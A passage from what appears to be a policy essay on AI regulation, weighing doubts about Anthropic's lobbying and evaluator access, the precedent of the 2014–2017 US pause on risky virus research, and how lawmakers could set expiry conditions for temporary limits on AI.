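Karpf's doubts about Anthropic's motives are harder to dismiss. According to Diario TI, a draft law from Anthropic, made public in October, would have overridden state laws, although the November essay says states should be free to go further. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever it writes in its essays. thezvi adds that the companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The delay has also not visibly hurt Anthropic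 so far, since its shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. All this is a good reason for legislators to write the details themselves, though it doesn't make the five principles wrong.

Limits that governments call temporary can also last much longer than planned. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous, while it worked out a policy. It didn't lift the pause until December 2017, more than three years later. Officials had little reason to hurry, because they would have been blamed for an accident, while hardly anyone would have noticed a delayed discovery. An AI regulator would face the same incentives.

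If a limit has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to win a vote, rather than the people who want to end it. That protects against a pause that lasts through inertia, but it also means the limit can lapse because Congress is deadlocked, even if the danger has grown. Legislators could reduce both risks by writing into the law what has to happen before the limit ends, such as developing a working test for a particular danger and hiring enough examiners to run it. They could also set a final date when the limit ends even if those conditions haven't been met, unless they vote to extend it.
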